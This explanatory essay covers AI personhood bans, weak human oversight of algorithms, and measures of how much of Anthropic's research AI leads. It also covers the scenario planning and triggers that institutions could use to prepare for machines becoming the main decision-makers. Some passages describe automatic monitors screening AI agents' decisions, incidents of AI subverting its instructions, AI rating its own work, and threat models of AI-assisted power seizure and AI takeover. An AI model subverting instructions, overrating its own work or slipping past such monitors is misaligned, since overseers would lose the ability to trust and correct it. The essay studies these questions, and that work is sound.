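Some legislatures have moved the other way and tried to prevent AI from gaining legal personhood. Idaho passed a statute in 2022 that denies personhood to artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. In 2024 Utah barred its courts and other public bodies from recognising AI, bodies of water, plants, the weather or astronomical objects as persons. The Idaho and Utah lists suggest that legislators were thinking at least as much about rivers like the Whanganui as about software. A bill introduced in Ohio in September 2025 focused more clearly on AI and would have declared AI systems non-sentient and barred them from owning property, managing companies and marrying.

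In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider several ways to deal with damage by robots, including compulsory insurance. One long-term option was to make the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the harm they caused. More than 150 experts signed a letter against the idea in 2018, and critics said it would let manufacturers escape responsibility. The Commission didn't take it up, and in 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI systems didn't need legal personality. The European Union chose instead to treat software as a product whose manufacturer can be liable for defects, and gave member states until 9 December 2026 to put this into national law.

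American law in 2026 was similar even in states without a ban on AI personhood. According to Salib and Goldstein, AI systems are the property of the companies that make them, and a contract between a person and an AI system is at best unenforceable. The bans therefore changed little when they passed. They make it harder for judges to recognise AI personhood case by case, but a legislature can repeal its ban at any time.

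There is a sensible case for these laws, because nobody has yet shown that courts need to make software a person, and firms would probably blame their mistakes on programs with no assets if they could. But a broad ban rules out even arrangements that mainly impose duties. A Utah court might be unable to make an ownerless program a defendant, though it could do so with a ship. It is less clear whether an A-corp would be lawful there, because the legal person would be the company, not the AI systems running it.

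The bans also protect only authority and title, so a company in Utah can let software choose its suppliers, set its prices and decide whom to hire, as long as the company itself signs the contracts.

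## How can an institution notice the shift and prepare before it is certain?

A company that lets software choose its suppliers can still sign every contract itself, and its accounts, board and staff numbers may look much as they did before. If machines became the main decision-makers in this way, an institution that waited for an obvious sign might notice far too late. It would do better to look for the change directly and decide in advance how it would respond.

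### Why nobody might notice

Managers usually delegate in small steps. Suppose a shop lets software place orders below £500 without approval, and raises the limit by half every year because nothing has gone wrong. After ten years the limit is almost £29,000, which covers nearly everything the shop buys. The managers approved each increase as a routine item at an annual meeting, where they never discussed whether software should do the purchasing.

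Even the company that supplies the software may find the line hard to draw. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reported that 43 per cent of the use of Anthropic's Claude models was automation, where the model does the task directly, and 57 per cent was collaboration. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called the difference between the two "subtle". Among businesses that connect Claude to their own systems, nearly eight in ten interactions were automated, according to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*. (The two figures describe different customers, so they don't show a trend.)

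Governments often try to keep people in charge by requiring officials to oversee algorithms. Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some prohibit software from deciding alone, some require that officials be free to overrule it, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require.

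An agency can get round a ban on fully automated decisions by having an official sign them. The power to overrule software helps only if officials use it well. Green cites evidence that they often follow bad advice, lose the skills to check it, and sometimes overrule good advice. In Kentucky, for example, judges overruled a risk-assessment tool's lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. Green also thinks oversight policies can do harm, because they make a faulty algorithm look safe and leave the official who signed to take the blame. He would require agencies to produce evidence that oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and to submit that evidence to public review.

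Poland provides a rare measurement of how often officials overrule software. From 2014 its job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil-liberties group. Although the clerks formally made every decision, the program almost certainly determined the outcome in practice. The government dropped the system in 2019.

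Courts can look beyond who formally makes a decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the credit scores that SCHUFA, a German agency, sells to banks. SCHUFA said that it only calculated a number and the banks made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. This test is close to the distinction between nominal and effective decisions, but it applies only when somebody sues and can show how much the bank relied on the score.

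Official statistics would not reveal the change either. National accounts attribute production and spending to households, companies, governments and other bodies that can own assets and owe debts. Statisticians treat software as an asset of its owner, like a lorry. If a supermarket spends £400 million on food, the accounts show the same figure whether its buyers or its software chose the farms. Employment surveys record whether people have a job, but not how many decisions they make in it.

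### An index of how much work AI leads

In September 2026, Anthropic proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that AI developers publish how much of their research is done by AI, how well they oversee their AI agents and how they divide their computing power. It has tried to measure how much of its own research it delegates to AI with a prototype called the R&D Automation Index.

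Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale behind the index, which Epoch AI developed. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution into use without a person. At AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic says that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and that none of the work it measured had reached AL5.

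Anthropic compiled the figures from internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company admits there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. If a model overrates its own contribution by the same amount every month, the trend will still be right even though the level is wrong. But Anthropic also improves its models, and a new model may rate differently, which could distort the trend.

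The share of tasks that an AI leads can also rise without people handing over any of theirs. Suppose a team leads 74 tasks and Claude leads none. If Claude then takes on 26 extra tasks that nobody would have had time for, it leads 26 per cent of the total, although the team still leads its original 74. An index that weighted tasks by importance would be less vulnerable to this, but somebody would have to choose the weights.

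For our question, the main weakness is that AL4 includes human supervision without measuring whether that supervision has any effect. Anthropic's figures on oversight help a little. Its agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and an automatic monitor checked each one and blocked about 21,000, or one in 47,000. Another automatic system flagged around 100,000 records of agents' activity a week, and about 50 cases a week reached a person, or roughly one for every 4.5 million decisions. Software did nearly all of the work of selecting those cases, although they may have been the right ones.

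Human review also holds up more work as AI gets faster. The Decoder reports that people checking code had become a bottleneck at Anthropic. A company in that position has a strong reason to check less, and it can do so without changing anyone's job title.

### Who decides that a warning has come?

An indicator is useful only if people agree on what it shows, and in 2026 specialists disagreed. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic said publicly in its August 2026 risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In a private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR used that version to calculate a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

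METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 still found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says the card put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. It also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read her colleagues' November report and thought the threshold "has already been crossed".

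Some of this disagreement may be about what to count. METR's November estimate of a rough doubling includes acceleration from every cause, and METR thought AI had probably caused most of it. If AI's share were 80 per cent, for example, AI alone would account for a speed-up of about 1.8 times. The same measurement would then have met a threshold of "twice as fast" but not one of "twice as fast because of AI".

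Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive with AI as without it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Progress on benchmarks was only 1.9 times as fast as before (range 1.5 to 2.8). These figures could both be true if other steps in research slow overall progress, but METR's earlier experiment with programmers is a good reason to distrust what people say about their own speed.

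Benchmarks become outdated. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that AI systems reach top scores within months on tests that researchers meant to stay difficult for years. An institution that chose one test score as its warning sign in 2024 would probably need another by now.

### Tests that an outsider could check

An institution can easily measure how often human reviewers overturn a system's decisions, but the rate is hard to interpret alone. Reviewers may approve 99 per cent of decisions because the software is excellent or because they aren't reading them.

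An auditor can separate these explanations by planting errors. Suppose reviewers at a bank overturn 100 of 10,000 loan decisions. The auditor adds another 200 decisions known to be wrong, and the reviewers catch 30, or 15 per cent. If they catch real errors at the same rate, and all 100 of their corrections were right, there were about 667 real errors and the reviewers missed about 567. The planted errors must be about as hard to spot as real ones, or the estimate will be wrong. Airports do something similar by projecting images of fake weapons onto the X-ray screens of security staff.

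The bank could also ask some reviewers to decide before they see the software's answer. If they disagree with the software in 20 per cent of cases when they decide first, but in only 2 per cent when they see its answer first, the software is determining the outcome in a large share of the cases that a person would have decided differently. The test is a fairly good measure of how much the software influences decisions, but it doesn't show whether the reviewers or the software are right.

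Authority is harder to test, because an institution may have the right to stop a system but be unable to do without it. The most direct test is to switch the system off for a day, perhaps in one branch, and count what the staff can still do. If the branch normally handles 500 applications a day and the staff manage 20, the bank could stop the software only by giving up 96 per cent of the branch's applications. British regulators already require banks to set limits on how long their important services may be interrupted and to test whether they can stay within them. They wrote those rules with computer failures and cyberattacks in mind, but they could ask for the same kind of evidence that staff can take over decisions from software.

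Switching a system off can also reveal lost skills. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who had started using AI to find bowel growths that can become cancerous. When the doctors worked without the AI, they found such growths in 22.4 per cent of examinations, down from 28.4 per cent before they had it. The study compared two periods rather than assigning doctors at random, so a heavier workload or different patients might explain some of the fall. If the result is right, a hospital that tested its doctors only with the AI switched on would have missed the decline.

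For AI developers, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than people, how researchers spend their time, and incidents in which AI subverts its instructions. An accountant could check the spending figure, which makes it harder to manipulate than a model's rating of itself. But capital's share would also rise without more automation if chips became more expensive or the company trained a larger model.

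Indicators that depend on voluntary admissions seem to work badly. Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers who announce mass layoffs to tick a box if automation was a reason. No employer ticked it in the first months. Perhaps automation had caused none of the layoffs, but employers also had nothing to gain from ticking the box and might have faced questions from the press.

### Planning for several futures

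*Scenario planning* means working out how a plan would perform in several different futures, not just the most likely one. For example, a pension fund might collect £200 million a year in contributions, pay out £300 million and own £5 billion of assets. Its trustees would start from a decision they already have to make, such as how much to keep in assets they can sell quickly.

They would then describe a few futures that differ in ways that matter to the decision. One might resemble the present. In another, AI spreads slowly and wages keep growing. At least one should have software making most purchase and investment decisions and people earning much less from work. If contributions halve in that future, the fund must find an extra £100 million a year, which is 2 per cent of its assets. The trustees would check whether their present plan would still work, then list the early signs they would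 expect in each future, such as contributions falling while company profits rise.

According to The Decoder, Anthropic has described three possible futures for AI. In the first, progress stalls. In the second, AI makes companies vastly more productive while people still set the direction. In the third, AI builds its own successors. The third is uncomfortable and easy to leave out, but a firm that planned only for the first two would be assuming that humans will remain the main decision-makers, which is the assumption it was trying to examine.

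Scenario planning became famous because Shell's planners had worked through a sharp rise in oil prices before the crisis of 1973, but one success at one company is weak evidence that the method works. In experiments that Paul Schoemaker published in 1993, writing scenarios led students to give wider ranges for uncertain quantities, which helps because most people's ranges are too narrow. But Philip Tetlock found that when political experts worked through detailed scenarios, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive futures added up to more than 100 per cent. Scenarios are therefore better for finding weaknesses in a plan than for estimating how likely each future is.

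*Conditional forecasts* can supply some of the missing numbers. A forecaster answers the same question twice, once assuming that AI progresses slowly and once assuming that it progresses rapidly. LEAP asked for such forecasts in its ninth round (19 May to 10 June 2026), and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work.

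| Median expert's forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe killing over 10% of people, by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| The same, by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| The same, 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

Reported cybercrime losses were nearly $21 billion in 2025, and the experts expect them to more than double by 2031 even if AI progress is slow. A bank can therefore strengthen its defences now without deciding which scenario it believes. It needs to judge how fast AI will progress only for spending that would be worthwhile if losses reached $70 billion but not if they reached $46 billion.

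The experts also saw a roughly 25 per cent chance that, with rapid progress, two more of the largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. Without assuming any scenario, they expected the number of authoritarian countries among them to stay about the same. None of these questions was about who will make decisions, though the machines described in the rapid scenario would be able to make most of them.

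A world with rapid AI progress may also differ in its laws or politics, so the gap between the columns can't be attributed to faster AI alone. Only one scenario can happen, so we can never score the forecasts for the other. There is also little direct evidence that conditional forecasts improve decisions.

A *premortem*, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularised in 2007, takes fewer resources than either method. Before adopting a plan, the people responsible imagine that some years have passed and the plan has failed badly. Each privately writes down why, they read out the reasons in turn, and then they change the plan. The pension fund's trustees might imagine that in 2036 they approved a disastrous investment because nobody left on the staff could value a private company without the software. They might then decide to keep two people who can do this.

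Veinott, Klein and Wiggins tested the premortem in 2010 with 178 people who evaluated a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. It reduced confidence in the plan more than ordinary criticism or listing pros and cons did. That is useful when planners are overconfident, but the experiment did not show that the plans got better. A common claim in articles is that premortems make people 30 per cent better at identifying the causes of future outcomes. This claim is based on a 1989 experiment in which people gave more reasons for an outcome when they took it as certain, but there was no way to check whether the reasons were correct.

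### Triggers agreed in advance

A *trigger* is a measurable event that commits an institution to act. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse worry that if every advance in AI is modest, people may never agree that something serious is happening. They suggest agreeing now on a trigger to mark its start, such as AI doing 50 per cent of the work of machine-learning researchers. The dispute over Anthropic's threshold suggests that people would also need to agree on who measures the 50 per cent, and how.

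IFP, an American think tank, proposes that policymakers specify which kinds of automated AI research could be dangerous, set thresholds for them, and plan a response in advance. If developers crossed a threshold, policymakers would encourage them to move computing power and staff into making AI safer or into spreading existing AI through the economy. The second option might slow the development of more powerful systems, but it would probably speed up the handover of ordinary business decisions to AI.

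Individuals benefit from plans of the form "if this happens, I will do that". Gollwitzer and Sheeran combined 94 tests in 2006 and found that such plans had a medium-to-large effect on whether people reached their goals. Evidence about institutions is more mixed. Since 1991 American regulators have had to act when a bank's capital falls below fixed thresholds. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, found that these triggers had come too late in the financial crisis to prevent widespread losses, because capital often falls only after a bank is in serious trouble.

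London's flood defences are a more encouraging case. The Environment Agency's plan for the Thames, published in 2012, lists options instead of committing to one forecast of the sea level. The agency monitors indicators such as sea-level rise and allows enough time to build each defence before London needs it. After the plan's first ten-year review, the agency brought forward the date for raising some of the defences from 2065 to 2050. But the sea rises by millimetres a year and anyone can measure it. A trigger for AI would have to rely on indicators that change faster and are more disputed.

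### What is preparation worth?

Suppose an unprepared institution would lose £20 million if machines took over most decisions in its field. Preparing now costs £1 million and cuts that loss to £10 million. If the chance of the shift is *p*, the expected cost in millions of pounds is 20*p* without preparation and 1 + 10*p* with it. Preparing therefore has the lower expected cost when 10*p* is more than 1, which means a chance above 10 per cent.

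The institution could instead spend 0.1 on a draft plan and some monitoring, and pay the other 1 only if a trigger fires. Suppose the trigger fires in time for 80 per cent of shifts, and gives a false alarm in 10 per cent of cases without a shift. If the shift comes, the institution pays 1 and loses 10 when the trigger fires in time, and loses 20 when it does not, which averages 12.8. If no shift comes, it spends an average of 0.1 on false alarms. Including the 0.1 for the plan and monitoring, the expected cost is 0.2 + 12.7*p*.

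| Chance of the shift | Do nothing | Prepare now | Cheap plan with a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.40 | 1.20 | 0.45 |
| 5% | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.84 |
| 10% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.47 |
| 20% | 4.00 | 3.00 | 2.74 |
| 40% | 8.00 | 5.00 | 5.28 |

The cheap plan is best when the chance of the shift is between about 3 and 30 per cent. Two trustees who put it at 5 and 25 per cent can therefore agree on what to do, even if neither persuades the other.

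The result depends heavily on the quality of the trigger. If it fires in time for only half of the shifts, the cheap plan is best only between about 4 and 15 per cent, and above that the institution should prepare at once. The calculation also assumes that preparation works as well after the trigger as before it. That assumption fails if training replacement staff takes two years and the trigger gives six months' warning.

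### What can wait and what cannot

MacAskill and Moorhouse consider the objection that we need not prepare because AI far more capable than people could solve most of the resulting problems for us. They accept this for some problems. Searching for new drugs by hand is less worthwhile if AI will soon do it much faster, and they see limited value in preparing now for technologies that would probably arrive late, such as nanotechnology.

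But they argue that some problems will come before the help does. For example, people could use moderately capable AI to seize power, and might then own the more capable systems that follow. Other problems come later, but the chance to deal with them ends early. Treaties take years to negotiate, and politicians and chief executives who take office now may still be there when the important decisions arrive. Machine-learning researchers can influence AI companies by refusing to work for them, but they will lose most of that influence once AI can do their research.

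Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose two countries are competing to build the most powerful AI, and one has a 20 per cent chance of winning everything. That country should prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent share, because most of the benefit of a huge fortune comes from the first part of it. Its rival might agree for the same reason. Once one country has won, it has no reason to share.

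An ordinary institution can sort its preparations by the same principle. The pension fund can wait to choose its software, since better products will be available next year. But it needs to act now to keep people who understand investments, because training new ones would take years, and it should not sign a twenty-year contract that prevents it from turning the software off.

### What governments and central banks have done

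Most official preparation so far has consisted of studies, monitoring and disclosure. Britain's Government Office for Science wrote five scenarios for AI in 2030, including one with highly capable autonomous agents and another titled "AI Disappoints". In February 2025 Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, described one future in which AI is adopted gradually and one in which it transforms the economy, though in both people use AI to extend what they can do. That June, two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas went further. They drew a chart of income per person in which one line shot upwards after an AI "singularity" and another fell to zero because humanity had died out. They saw little evidence for giving either outcome much weight.

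A 2024 survey by the Bank of England and Britain's financial regulator asked firms how far they delegate decisions to AI. Of the uses of AI that firms reported, 55 per cent involved some automated decision-making, but only 2 per cent were fully autonomous. These figures come closer to measuring who decides than a count of firms that use AI. But they have the weakness Green identified, because a use in which an employee approves everything would not count as fully autonomous.

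Legislators have mostly required oversight and reporting. The EU's AI Act will require developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and it explicitly mentions the danger of relying on these systems too much. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and tell the state about catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The last requirement matters here because Anthropic's fastest progress was in models it had not released.

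Governments can also act abruptly. On 12 June 2026, the United States suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which were already in use. LEAP's median expert had just given an even chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The June order was not a restriction of that kind, because it came after the models' release. A hospital abroad that relied on one of them would have needed a plan to work without it, whatever its staff believed about the long-term future of human decision-making.

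### Could preparing do harm?

Early rules may be wrong because legislators don't yet know what they are regulating. In 1865 Parliament limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour and required someone to walk ahead of each one with a red flag. The drafters were thinking of heavy steam engines that frightened horses. Parliament dropped the flag in 1878 but kept the walker until 1896, by which time the law was also holding back the motor car. An expiry date would have forced Parliament to reconsider, but a rule that expires may lapse just when people start to need it.

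Preparing for the shift can also help bring it about. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to train civil servants to use advanced AI, so that they are not helpless when events speed up, but civil servants who use it every day may also hand over more of their decisions. They favour considering some legal rights for AI systems but warn that certain rights could make an AI takeover easier. Several of the rules proposed for machine actors carry the same risk. They also suggest that starting rapid progress earlier might be safer because it would spread the change over a longer period, but if they are wrong, an earlier start would only bring the danger closer.

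Measuring the shift has a similar drawback. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, defended the company's redactions to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). He argued that publishing what was driving the acceleration would hand other developers "a roadmap", though he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His argument is reasonable, but it also serves Anthropic's interest in protecting its trade secrets. A government could reduce the conflict by letting inspectors see everything while publishing only whether a threshold had been crossed, much as bank examiners read confidential accounts. The public would then have to trust the inspectors, who would need to understand the evidence without relying on the company's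 own AI to explain it.
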